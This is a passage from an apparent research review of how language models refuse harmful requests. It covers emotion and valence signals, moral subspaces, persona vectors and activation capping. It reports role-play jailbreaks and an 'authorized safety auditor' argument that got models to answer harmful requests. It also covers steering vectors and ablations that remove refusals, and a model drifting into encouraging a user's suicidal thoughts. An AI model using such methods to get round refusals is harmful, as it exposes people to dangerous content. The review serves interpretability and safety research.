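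Some evidence from safety refusals suggests that the start of the reply is a sensitive point. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) gave Llama 3 8B a harmless request and moved the activation into a "refusal basin" only at the first token of the reply. But this intervention changes the activation, which carries much more information than the choice of one word.

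### How much of a refusal is courtesy?

Many models no longer apologize when they refuse, which weakens the idea that refusals are gloomy because they are apologetic. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting a model's reasoning mode as a separate model. They classified the replies using categories from research on how people refuse one another. GPT-5.5 did most of the labelling, and its apology labels matched human labels in 97% of a validation sample.

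Models failed to comply with 77% of the prompts, and 90% of those refusals were explicit. None of the 16 models softened a refusal with a hedge such as "I don't think I can". Models gave an explanation before the "no" in only 3% of refusals. Eight of the models apologized in at most 4% of their refusals, even though "unfortunately" and "I'm afraid" counted as apologies.

| Model | Apologizes | Calls the request wrong | Offers other help |
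|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 72% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 88% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 61% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 82% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11% | 33% |

The last row matters most for the lexical account, because Llama 3.1 8B is the model in which Sun and colleagues found the strongest effect and did all their work on signature words. The model didn't apologize in any of its 183 refusals. In 77% of them it also gave no reason, usually writing just "I can't fulfill that request." Apologizing therefore doesn't explain the link between refusal and calm or gloom in this model. The link could still depend on the phrase "I can't", but that phrase is blunt rather than polite.

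The fixed phrase may also make Llama unusually easy to steer. If nearly all its refusals depend on one opening, a small change in the probability of that opening affects them all. Qwen3-8B, whose refusals are more varied and avoid an explicit "no" 31% of the time, was harder to steer. This fits the idea that the words of a refusal carry the link, but the two models differ in many other ways.

OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0–4%. Li, Wang and colleagues found that disapproval is now the more typical tone, and that 70% of refusals give ethical reasons. This change could affect which emotions overlap with refusal, so overlaps measured in older models may not hold in newer ones. Apology conveys an unpleasant but subdued emotion, while disapproval is closer to anger, which Sofroniew and colleagues found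 active in Claude as it described how a request would exploit vulnerable people.

The lack of hedging seems specific to refusals. Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, had people and three large models give feedback on performances such as a piano recital. The models relied more than people did on hedging and indirectness, even where people preferred compliments and warmth. So models can soften bad news, but they usually don't when they refuse. The comparison is loose because the two studies mostly tested different models.

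### Politeness inside the model

No study appears to have measured a politeness direction and compared it with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The closest work is Kazei's, which used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Qwen3-1.7B into features. Seven of these features made up much of the difference between "I don't know" refusals and wrong answers. One produces the opening word "As", and the others relate to hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing, "please", the first person and apology.

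The apology feature was active in 97% of the refusals, but none of them contained the word "sorry". Pushing the activation along that feature didn't produce apologies, even at strengths where the "As" feature completely determined the opening. Kazei describes the apology feature as a marker of register, the formal and deferential style of the reply. So a model can carry a signal related to apology while it refuses, without apologizing and without that signal causing the refusal. An overlap between refusal and politeness could likewise be purely geometric, without politeness causing the refusal.

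This evidence has limits. The apology feature distinguishes refusals from wrong answers less well than the other six do. Its label comes from the words it promotes, "sorry" and "oops", but it might represent falling short of what the user wanted. The autoencoder was trained on the base model and captures only half of the variation in these activations. Politeness when admitting ignorance may also have little to do with politeness when refusing to help build a weapon.

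Researchers could run the missing test with existing tools by ablating neurons for apology and for guilt or regret when a model is given harmful requests, which would show whether its refusals depend on them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists such neurons in Gemma 3 27B but does not test them against refusal. Finding a politeness direction would require polite and rude versions of the same answers and of the same refusals, so that politeness varied while the decision to answer or refuse stayed fixed.

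How a team builds its refusal direction would affect such a test, because some methods build it from polite phrases. *Guiding Giants* (2025) contrasts phrases such as "I apologize" and "I'm sorry" with phrases such as "Of course" and "I'd be happy", so its direction is bound to contain some of the contrast between regret and cheerfulness. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids a related problem, directions that merely suppress refusal words, by searching only the first 80% of layers.

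### Training on varied refusals

If refusal training repeats the same words, the words could shape the refusal signal itself. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, explains how and tests the idea in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. During training, the model sees a harmful request paired with a refusal, and its parameters change to make the refusal's first token r more likely. At the last layer, the change that would help most moves the activation in the direction

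w_r − (the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions)

When every refusal begins with the same token, every harmful request is pushed toward the same vector w_r. Over many examples, this could concentrate refusal in a single direction. Labunets measures the variety of openings by their stable rank, which for first tokens is 1 divided by the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. It is 1 when all refusals start with the same token and 16 when they are spread evenly over 16 tokens. Llama's refusals, 83.4% of which begin with "I", would have a stable rank of 1.2.

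Labunets checked the explanation by taking one small training step on each prompt. Steps toward the first word of a refusal moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps toward a compliant reply or a random English word moved them the opposite way. At a middle layer, the main axis of the changes from the refusal steps had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction, so the first word accounts for a good part of the direction but not all of it.

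In the more important experiment, Labunets trained separate copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with each copy learning 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings. Once a copy reached a refusal rate of at least 60%, Labunets computed its refusal direction and ablated it. In copies that had learned more openings, the refusal signal was spread over more directions and ablation removed fewer refusals. Labunets also tracked two of the copies through training, and the largest drop in refusal rate from ablation was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16.

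Wording can therefore shape the geometry of refusal, at least in this model. This supports the possibility that some overlap between refusal and tone is real but comes from the training text. It also suggests that steering toward a mood that makes one refusal opening less likely should weaken refusal less in a model that has learned 16 openings. Labunets did not test this prediction. The experiments only ablated a single direction, in one small model, and computed each direction from the same prompts used to test it.

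The experiment also varied the number of openings but not their tone. To test whether apologetic training links refusal to unpleasant emotion, a researcher could train one copy of a model on apologetic refusals and another on cheerful ones, with equally varied first words. If the apologetic copy's refusal direction were more closely aligned with unpleasantness, and pushing that copy toward cheerfulness overcame its refusals more easily, the wording of the training data would be a cause of the entanglement.

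## Does refusal draw on a general sense of good and bad?

The positions of refusal words explain little of the effect that emotion steering has on refusal, so some of that effect may begin earlier, while the model is evaluating the request. The model may place everything it reads on a broad scale from bad to good and refuse requests that fall too low. Gloomy wording or an unpleasant subject would then make refusal more likely even if it added no danger, and cheerful wording would make it less likely. Alternatively, refusal may depend on a narrow signal for harm. A model could then register that a request is sad, ugly or unfair without becoming more likely to refuse it, and emotion would have to affect refusal in some other way.

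### One axis for "good" and "true"

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) make the most direct case for a broad scale in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements on contested topics, such as the legality of abortion, and applied principal component analysis to the activations at the last token of the prompt. At layer 28 of 48, the main axis accounted for 26.3% of the variance. A statement's position along it correlated with the model's answer at r = 0.89.

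Lu and colleagues call this the valence-assent axis, because it seems to cover both what the model favours and what it accepts as fact. Pushing the model along the axis changed how positively it judged news headlines. It also changed which word the model picked from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no clear effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

The push also controlled answers to factual questions, even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. When pushed toward the wrong answer, the model agreed that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically and explained that "i" comes before "h". When asked about frogs and toads, it stressed their differences if pushed one way and their shared classification if pushed the other way. The axis had similar effects in all eight models the team tested, including Llama-3.1-8B.

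To check what the valence-assent axis represents, the team built a second axis from judgements of whether words were positive or negative, and a third from judgements of whether simple claims about the alphabet were true. In Qwen2.5-14B, words' positions on the valence-assent axis and the word axis correlated at r = 0.964, and the alphabet claims' positions on the valence-assent axis and the truth axis correlated at r = 0.995. These correlations overstate how much the axes overlap. If the words fall into two tight clusters, almost any direction that separates the clusters will produce positions that correlate nearly perfectly, whatever else that direction encodes. The valence-assent axis had a similarity of 0.556 to the word axis and 0.640 to the truth axis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarities were 0.555 and 0.382.

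That is still a lot of overlap, but it may not come from a sense of good and bad. In all three tasks the model gives a verdict, and the team read the activations just before it did, so the shared part could represent being about to say yes. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction makes a model answer "No" even when asked whether a bomb could cause harm, so refusal might overlap with a yes-or-no axis because refusing is a way of saying no. Lu and colleagues did not include refusal among their tasks, so it is unknown whether pushing a model toward yes makes it comply.

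*The Value Axis* (2026) describes another broad evaluative axis, in Qwen3-8B, that represents whether the model is on the right track. On 25 held-out criteria, it distinguished text from before and after the model met the criterion with an AUROC of at least 0.95. This axis concerns the model's own progress, which is quite different from whether a user's request is bad.

### Moral value leaks into grammar and price

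If a model has a general scale of goodness, one kind of value should distort its ratings of another. *Value Entanglement* tests this with sentences about 17 actions, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. One set describes each action with four levels of grammatical error. Another adds an irrelevant object whose price varies across four levels, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist.

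People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated (r = 0.05), but morality affected many models' grammar ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, people rated the grammar of a well-formed sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop 8.22, while Qwen2.5-7B rated it −3.77. Grammatical errors and prices, in contrast, hardly affected the models' moral ratings.

Immoral acts are also unpleasant, so the moral leak into ratings of grammar and economic value might really come from pleasantness. To test this, the researchers built matching sentence sets from morally neutral scenes, ranging from a hot bath on a cold day to a dead rat behind a cupboard. Across 30 combinations of model and sentence set, moral ratings had a mean correlation of 0.48 with ratings of grammar or economic value, compared with 0.28 for pleasantness ratings. The moral leak was already significant in all 30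 combinations, which biases the comparison somewhat towards morality.

The case against valence is clearer for grammar than for economic value. For grammar, the mean correlations were 0.37 for morality and 0.18 for pleasantness, and pleasantness correlated significantly in only one of 11 models. For economic value, the individual results average about 0.54 for morality and 0.32 for pleasantness, and pleasantness correlated significantly in eight of 19 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, pleasantness had a stronger correlation with economic value than morality did (0.85 versus 0.73). But morality in that model still correlated with economic ratings at 0.46 and with grammar ratings at 0.30 when the researchers made morality and pleasantness vary more independently and adjusted for pleasantness.

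Changing the moral signal also changed the other ratings. Flipping the sign of each activation's component along a moral direction raised the correlation between Qwen2.5-7B's economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Removing the component by ordinary ablation had no reliable effect. The improvement is a little puzzling, because if the moral signal were simply added to the price signal, flipping it should reverse its effect on the ratings without making them more accurate. Perhaps flipping it at one layer offset moral information that reached the answer by other routes.

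Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no leak. Some of the leak in other models comes from how they understand the question. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the correlation between moral and economic ratings fell from 0.89 to 0.01 when the prompt explained that economic value meant the purchase price, regardless of moral or emotional connotations. Asking models to reason step by step also removed most of the leak into grammar, but a model that starts refusing with its first word has no chance to correct itself this way.

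Some evidence also suggests that different kinds of moral content share a signal. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained separate probes in OLMo-2 1B for six moral themes, including harm, cheating and betrayal. The six probe directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. If refusal used this shared signal, requests involving cheating or betrayal should trigger refusal, as dangerous requests do. But Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether the shared signal is specific to moral content or a response to any emotionally charged text.

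### Moral knowledge forms before refusal

In a later paper, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) directly examined whether refusal uses a model's moral knowledge. The study mainly used OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes copies of the model from different stages of training.

The study represents moral knowledge as a moral subspace, a small set of directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones. For example, a text about a driver who stops to help a fallen cyclist might be paired with one about a driver who slows down near a cyclist and waits for the light. Because the morally loaded texts are compared with neutral ones, these directions may capture whether something is morally relevant as much as whether it is good or bad.

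The moral subspace formed early. After 1,000 training steps, its cosine similarity with its form at the end of pretraining was 0.869, and this later rose to 0.999. The first stage of post-training rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees, to a cosine similarity of 0.757, and later stages did not rotate it further.

Refusal changed much more during post-training. In the pretrained model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests had a cosine of 0.155 with the finished model's refusal direction, while 95% of random directions from a covariance-matched null had a cosine below 0.070. The pretrained model therefore has a weak precursor of refusal, but most of the refusal direction comes from post-training.

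Reblitz-Richardson contrasts 0.155 with 0.999, but 0.757 is a fairer comparison for 0.155 because both span post-training. The precursor, like the moral subspace, was stable in late pretraining. The gap between 0.155 and 0.757 is still large, but some of it may come from the chat template. The study measured refusal at a template token just before the reply, and a pretrained model is unlikely to have learned what that token is for.

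### Refusing and disapproving

Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of only 0.10 between the refusal direction and a judgement direction in OLMo-3. If refusing a request were a form of moral disapproval, the two directions should be more similar. The judgement direction was built from the difference between activations that precede approving and disapproving verdicts. Both directions were taken from the decision token, the last template token before the model replies.

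Even unrelated directions can have a sizeable cosine here, because activations at the decision token vary along few directions. The participation ratio, which estimates how many, is 14.7 for OLMo-3, out of 4,096 dimensions. Two unrelated directions would then typically have a cosine of about 1/√14.7, or 0.26. In the study's null distribution, 95% of cosines were below 0.41.

The measured cosine of 0.10 therefore shows no detectable link between refusal and moral judgement. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model actively separates the two, but roughly a third of unrelated pairs would have a cosine that small. The test could also miss a real overlap of 0.3. The results for Qwen2.5-7B (a cosine of 0.32 against a null of 0.42) and Llama-3.1-8B (0.08 against 0.51) have the same weakness.

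### Swapping parts of matched requests

A more informative experiment changes what the model has registered about a request and measures how the refusal signal responds. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of matched requests with opposite moral verdicts. An illustrative pair asks for help embezzling an employer's funds and for help managing them honestly. The procedure, called interchange patching, works as follows:

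1. Run the model on both requests and record the activations that carry information to the decision token.
2. Replace one request's activations with the other's, and measure how far the decision token moves along the refusal direction. This is the full effect.
3. Repeat the swap, but exchange only the part of the activations that lies along the k strongest directions of an enlarged moral subspace. Everything else stays as it was.
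4. Divide the restricted effect by the full effect:

R(k) = (effect of swapping k moral directions) / (effect of swapping everything)

An R(k) near 1 would mean those k directions carry nearly all the information that affects refusal. The study calculated the same ratio for the judgement direction.

| Moral directions swapped | Share of the judgement effect | Share of the refusal effect | 95% interval for refusal |
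|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | −1% to 7% |
| 3 | 46% | 27% | 14% to 48% |
| 8 | 59% | 22% | 11% to 40% |
| 16 | 66% | 24% | 13% to 41% |

As the moral subspace widened, swapping it had a growing effect on OLMo-3's moral judgements, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after three directions. Swapping the harm direction alone produced 33% of the refusal effect, at least as much as swapping all 16 moral directions together. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal depends on harm and draws little on the other moral content that its judgements rely on.

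The pattern is suggestive, but 42 pairs are too few to establish it. In a related comparison, the moral subspace accounted for 21 percentage points more of the judgement effect than of the refusal effect, with a 95% interval from −7 to 39. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about 140 pairs would settle the question. The 42 pairs include 19 from a replication, which found a similar plateau for refusal. But both runs used the same set of pairs for the judgement figures, so the replication didn't retest them.

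The claim that "refusal reads harm" is also stronger than the numbers support, because the harm direction accounts for only a third of the effect. Even if harm and the 16 moral directions contributed separately, they would together account for 57%. The remaining 43% could include other aspects of harm, or the request's subject, wording or pleasantness.

Another experiment suggests that moral judgement may influence refusal after all. When Reblitz-Richardson ablated the judgement direction at one layer, OLMo-3 refused 74 of 100 harmful requests instead of 62. Twelve requests switched to refusal and none switched the other way, while ablating random directions changed no decisions. But ablating the refusal direction in the same way also raised refusals, to 78, and changed half of the model's decisions one way or the other. Removing the refusal direction from the model's weights instead, as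 Arditi and colleagues did, eliminated refusals on a similar test. The single-layer method evidently does more than switch off one signal.

OLMo-3 may also be an unusual model to generalize from. It refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests in a series that grew increasingly harmful. A model that refuses so rarely might well use less of its moral knowledge than one that refuses readily.

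### Other models behave differently

Qwen2.5-7B falls in between. Swapping 16 moral directions produced 54% of the full refusal effect, compared with 38% for harm alone. So its refusal seems to use more than a single harm signal, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether refusal uses less moral content than judgement does.

The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, is correlational. While the model reasons, its refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.49 with the direction for harm and 0.13 with the direction for the moral content that remains after removing harm. Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the patching experiment on this model, partly because no single direction removed its refusals without making the output incoherent.

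The study did show that GPT-OSS's refusals depend on what it writes while reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, the model refused in all seven cases. Arguments for complying, such as a claim that the user was an authorized safety auditor, made it answer six of ten harmful requests, and five of ten in a repeat. Broader ideas of good and bad could therefore influence a reasoning model's refusals through its written reasoning, even if its refusal direction mostly tracks harm. The study tested arguments about danger and permission, so it doesn't show whether a sad or cheerful train of thought would have the same effect.

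Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception to the narrow account. At layer 12, swapping the moral subspace produced 85% of the refusal effect and 79% of the judgement effect, while swapping the harm direction alone produced 59% of the refusal effect. At the same layer in OLMo-3, swapping the moral subspace produced 43% of the refusal effect and 53% of the judgement effect. This gap between refusal and judgement is much smaller than OLMo-3's gap in the main experiment, but its refusal still depends on moral content only about half as much as Llama's.

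Llama's refusal was also harder to separate from its moral judgement. Removing the refusal direction from the weights cut refusals from 90% to 47.5% and lowered accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left accuracy at about 75%. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction eliminated refusals and slightly raised accuracy. Refusal and moral judgement are therefore causally entangled in Llama, even though the cosine similarity between their directions (0.08) was the lowest of the three models.

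In their steering experiments, Sun and colleagues found the largest effect of excitement on refusal in Llama-3.1-8B. If that model's refusals use unusually broad moral content, emotion may have more ways to affect them than in OLMo-3. Sun and colleagues also found a weaker effect in two Qwen3 models, which suggests that it isn't confined to Llama, but nobody has run the patching experiment on those models.

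In Llama, swapping in harmless content weakened the refusal signal at layers 8, 12 and 14 but not at layer 16, where swapping in harmful content still strengthened it. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16. An emotion that makes a harmful request seem more acceptable would therefore probably have to act in the first half of the network, though one that only changes the wording of the reply could act later.

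### Pleasantness without a change in harm

None of these experiments tests emotional valence itself. The pairs in the patching experiment differ in harm, but they probably differ in valence too, since a request to embezzle money is less pleasant than one to keep honest accounts. If valence contributes to refusal, its effect would appear as part of the moral subspace, the harm direction or the unexplained remainder, depending on where the model represents it.

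One control comes close to answering this question. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether Llama's apparent use of broad moral content was instead a response to several kinds of harm. The study built four directions from requests of increasing severity and measured their overlap with the moral directions that drive refusal. The severity directions captured 21% of the moral directions. Four directions built from differences in sentiment captured 24%, and random directions captured less than 0.2%.

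Reblitz-Richardson uses sentiment only as a comparison, to show that harm doesn't account for Llama's broad reading. But in that comparison, sentiment overlapped with the moral content behind Llama's refusals about as much as the severity of harm did. Part of that overlap may be common to any contrast between texts, since directions for syntax and formality captured up to 14%. The evidence is also only geometric, because the study did not swap the sentiment directions by themselves to see whether the refusal signal changed.

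The patching method could test this with pairs of requests that are equally harmful but differ in pleasantness, much as the hot bath and the dead rat do in *Value Entanglement*. Pleasantness seems more likely to affect refusal in Llama, where sentiment overlaps with the content that drives refusal. In OLMo-3, any effect would have to come mostly from the part of refusal's input that neither harm nor the moral subspace explains.

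## How does the persona a model adopts affect refusal?

The models in those experiments answered as ordinary assistants, but a chat model can also play other characters, and a villain might comply with a request that an assistant would refuse. A model's persona is the character it adopts. Post-training makes a helpful assistant the default, and in a role-play attack, a user tries to replace that default by telling the model to play someone who would comply. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested such attacks on three open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters. (This is not the Lu group that described the valence-assent axis.) The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions plainly, and 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when a role-play attack came before the question.

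Personas can also reduce refusals when nobody designed them as attacks. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found that giving a model either of two personas sharply reduced its refusals in a social psychology task about sharing rewards between groups. Both personas included descriptions of traits, so it is unclear whether a name alone would have had the same effect.

### Building a persona vector

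The standard method comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, set out its steps:

1. Write instructions that bring out a trait, such as evil, and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and discard answers that fall short on either.
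4. Average the activations over the words of the remaining answers, and subtract the average for the suppressed trait from the average for the expressed one.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues built seven persona vectors this way in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, for evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humour. Several of these traits are pleasant or unpleasant, so a persona vector can contain valence for the same reason a refusal direction can.

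Models seem to learn characters long before they learn to refuse. Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract working persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after 0.22% of its pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with their final versions, yet they still steered the finished chat model. Reblitz-Richardson found that most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3-7B comes from post-training, so developers teach refusal to a model that can already play malicious characters.

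### How far a model is from its default

Lu and colleagues wanted one measure that would cover all characters. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five versions of each role's instructions. They averaged the activations for each role, keeping only answers in which the model took on the role, and recorded the model's ordinary answers to the same questions. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

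v = (average activation as the default assistant) − (average of the fully role-played characters)

The axis lies close to the direction along which the roles differ most. Consultants and evaluators are near the assistant end, while bards, ghosts and tricksters are toward the other end.

The team had a model answer a harmless question in a role and then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The role itself also mattered, since "demon" led to more harmful answers than "angel" even though the two were about equally far from the assistant.

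A model can also start refusing again when it returns to its default persona. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B played a broker of inside information and answered several unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, which moved the model back toward its default assistant persona. When the user next made a harmful request, about a fake passport, the model refused in half of the reruns.

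Emotion can move a model along this axis without any instruction to play a role. In simulated conversations, models stayed close to their default persona during coding and writing tasks but drifted from it in therapy-like talks and discussions of their own nature. Users' painful disclosures were among the messages that led to drift. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B grew less like the assistant as it talked with a simulated user in distress, and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts.

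Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found a possible mechanism in two smaller models. They identified sparse autoencoder features that separate a detached assistant from a model immersed in a role or story. Strong emotion from the user sometimes activated these features when the model had no assigned role, immediately in Gemma-3-4B and over several turns in Llama-3.1-8B. Role-play personas also kept a core of the assistant's features, so a model in character is still partly the assistant. Neither team reports refusal rates for its emotional conversations.

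### Capping the drift

If leaving the default persona makes harmful answers more likely, holding a model near it should help. Lu and colleagues did this with activation capping:

h′ = h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest allowed position along it. When an activation's position is above τ, the minimum is zero and the formula leaves the activation unchanged. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. Ordinary steering would push every activation, including those already in the normal range.

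The team set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions they had recorded, roughly the position of the average default answer. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Capping reduced harmful answers to role-play attacks by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Given the success rates above, 26% to 35% of attacks would still produce harmful answers after a 60% cut.

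Capping probably does more damage than those four tests show. The team chose the layers and the cap that did best on the same tests, which makes the results look better than they should. None of the tests covers overrefusal, or the fiction and role-play that users legitimately want, where capping seems most likely to do harm.

Capping is also a problem in other languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, built the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, although the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state was already below the cap calibrated on English. Capping would therefore change ordinary answers in all of them, most of all in languages with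 little training text.

A model can become more like the assistant without refusing much more. When Lu and colleagues steered models toward the assistant end, harmful answers fell sharply, but refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Mostly the models stayed on the subject and gave harmless advice. Llama, playing an eco-extremist, suggested boycotts instead of the vandalism it had suggested before. Zhong and Li found that the refusal direction points slightly away from the assistant end, with cosines of −0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B and −0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B.

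### A persona for compliance

Zhong and Li make the strongest claim about persona and refusal. They argue that a model with a compliant persona still recognizes harm and computes a refusal, but the persona blocks the refusal from being expressed at the last of the three stages that Lee, Breck and Arditi described. Adding Zhong and Li's compliance vector nearly eliminated refusals in Llama, although the vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only −0.18. In Qwen, the cosine similarity was −0.28 and refusals fell by more than half.

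This vector probably does not represent a persona. One of the instructions for bringing out the trait tells the model not to replace an answer with "warnings, redirections, or refusals", while one of the contrasting instructions reads "Always deflect, redirect, or refuse." The questions included a request for just the facts, with no warnings or caveats. Subtracting the contrasting set from the first gives something close to answering minus refusing, so adding the vector should reduce refusals.

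The compliance vector's small cosine with the refusal direction (−0.18) doesn't show that the vector represents a persona, because it could still be another refusal direction with its sign reversed. Joad and colleagues found that two refusal directions built from different prompts can have a cosine of only about 0.10. Zhong and Li also built vectors for eight other traits, including patience and arrogance, but they report only how these affect hostility, emotional attunement and coherence. The case for a persona gate would be much stronger if a patience vector also suppressed refusals.

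The answers that replaced the refusals are also hard to interpret. In Llama, 42.2% of answers counted as real compliance and 56.2% as "degenerate", which Zhong and Li describe as typically incoherent or off-topic. But they applied this label to any answer that contained no refusal phrase and that an automatic judge did not rate as harmful. Some of the 56.2% may therefore be readable text, since unsteered Qwen received the label 25.9% of the time and steered answers to 50 harmless questions were all coherent. The 42.2% also looks too high, because the average answer scored 0.61 for harmful information on a scale from 0 to 3, where 1 means generic background or warnings.

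### Adding the vector and taking it away

To locate the effect, Zhong and Li added the compliance vector at layer 20 and ablated the same direction at various layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Qwen2.5-7B has 28.

| Intervention | Refusals in Llama | Refusals in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliance added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added, then ablated at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
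| Added, with ablation at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Added, with ablation at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added, with ablation at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Added, with a random direction ablated at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li present the recovery to 96.8% as their best evidence, but it follows from the arithmetic. If u is the compliance direction at length one and s is the size of the push, then adding and ablating at the same layer gives

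(h + su) − ((h + su) · u) u = h − (h · u) u

The push s has disappeared. Any vector that suppresses refusal, by any mechanism, would pass this test. The failure at layer 18 is equally uninformative, because that ablation happens before the push.

The layer 20 result also shows how the model behaves without either the push or its own compliance component. If that component normally held refusals back, removing it should have made the model refuse more. Llama's refusal rate had almost no room to rise, but Qwen's did, and it fell from 69.0% to 67.1%. The experiment therefore gives little sign that this direction regulates refusal when nobody is steering the model.

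The results at layers 22 and 24 are more useful. Two layers have already processed the push by the end of layer 22, yet ablating it there restored 88% of Llama's lost refusals, so most of the effect must come from later layers that use the compliance component. Ablating it at layer 24 restored only half of the lost refusals in Llama and 17% in Qwen, so much of the effect had already occurred by then. This is evidence that a push at layer 20 acts late, but the experiment could never have found an early effect, because a push at layer 20 can't change what earlier layers have computed. The random direction is also a weak control, because it contains almost none of the push and ablating it leaves the push in place.

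Zhong and Li also argue that adding the refusal direction back works only in late layers. With the compliance vector in place, Llama refused 2.6% of requests when they added the direction at layer 14, 42.8% when they added it at layer 22, and 65.5% when they added it at layers 22 and 24. They conclude that the persona blocks a refusal the model has already computed.

After the early addition, however, Llama Guard 3 flagged 98.1% of the answers as unsafe, even though the score for harmful information fell from 0.61 to 0.01. Answers without harmful information aren't compliance, and Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may introduce a separate failure. The late additions have a similar problem. With refusal added at both layers, at least 29% of all answers contained a refusal phrase but were still flagged as unsafe. Either adding refusal restored refusal phrases more than actual refusal,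 or the classifier misjudges steered text.

### Earlier effects of persona

Beckmann and Butlin take nearly the opposite view of timing, arguing that a persona vector works like an early switch that selects among many patterns of behaviour the model already has. They cite experiments in which persona steering worked best in a narrow band of central layers and had essentially no effect in late ones.

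One of those experiments changed how the model represented the user. In *Who's asking?*, Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 13B on 100 requests, most of them harmful but reworded to look less suspicious, and it answered 39%. Subtracting a vector for "the user is selfish" at layer 13 of 40 raised this to about 52%, while subtracting a refusal vector raised it to only about 42%. The refusal vector was a weak comparison, though, because it came from yes-or-no questions about whether it was appropriate to respond, and Arditi and colleagues' method is far more effective.

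Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a technique that has a model put its own activations into words, and found that some user personas led the model to interpret dangerous requests more charitably. The model's impression of the user can therefore affect how it detects harm, before it decides whether to refuse. A persona that the model itself adopts might not work the same way.

The two accounts of timing may both be partly right, because persona probably affects refusal at more than one depth. Layer 20 of 32 isn't especially late, and Lu and colleagues got their best results from capping layers between 70% and 89% of the way through the network, which doesn't fit the claim that late layers hardly matter.

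### What an evil persona prefers

If a persona acted only as a late gate, the model should evaluate a harmful task the same way whatever character it was playing. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used its choices to score how much it preferred each one. They then trained a probe to predict these scores from activations at the end of the user's request. The probe's direction, which they call the preference vector, predicted preferences for new tasks with a correlation of r = 0.87.

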